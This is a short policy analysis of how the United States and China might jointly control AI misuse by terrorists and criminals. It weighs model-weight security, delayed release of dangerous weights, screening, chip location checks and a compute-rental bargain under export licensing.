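Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants consider whether their governments could coordinate against the misuse of AI by groups such as terrorists. An official arrangement would probably have to apply the same rule in both countries without changing the size of the American lead, and several existing controls could be changed to meet those conditions.

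| Control | What the United States would give up | What China would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum security for dangerous weights | Companies' freedom to set their own standards | The same |
| A delay before anyone publishes dangerous weights | Early release of its own open models, and use of the rule to exclude Chinese ones | Some sales and influence from immediate release |
| Screening for dangerous uses | Tests based on nationality | Some privacy for its companies' customers |
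| Location checks on exported chips | Any power to shut the chips down remotely | Secrecy about where imported chips are |

Securing model weights would be the easiest control for both governments to accept, because each would only be protecting its own companies. It would also make it harder for each side's spies to steal the other's weights, but neither government could openly object to that. Neither could easily check the other's security, but each would have its own reasons to maintain it.

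Delaying the publication of model weights would do more against terrorists and criminals, and would also be easier to check, because everyone can see when a company has published them. Both governments might require developers to test new models for help with biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. If a model exceeded an agreed level, its developer would keep the weights private for a year and give defenders in both countries access to the model.

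The two governments would have to agree on the tests, and detailed test questions about pathogens could help an attacker. A developer might also leak its own weights and blame a thief. The biggest difficulty is that the delay would hurt China more, because American companies could keep selling access to closed models. A fair rule would also have to keep the same dangerous abilities restricted in closed models, as they are in the public version of GPT-6 Astra.

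Beijing might still want something in return, and rented computing would be a better offer than chips, because the owner of a data centre in Malaysia could end a rental if China broke the agreement, while chips already in Shenzhen would stay there. BIS reviews licences under the November rule case by case, so it could allow a Chinese developer to rent more than 750 chips on condition that the developer guarded dangerous weights and delayed their release. Washington would have to accept that some of this computing would help a rival, and Beijing that its companies would depend on computing the United States could cut off.

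Neither government has proposed such an exchange. Moolenaar and others in Congress would probably see it as helping an enemy. Chinese officials have watched American policy change several times since 2022, and would want to know why this licence would last longer than the others.
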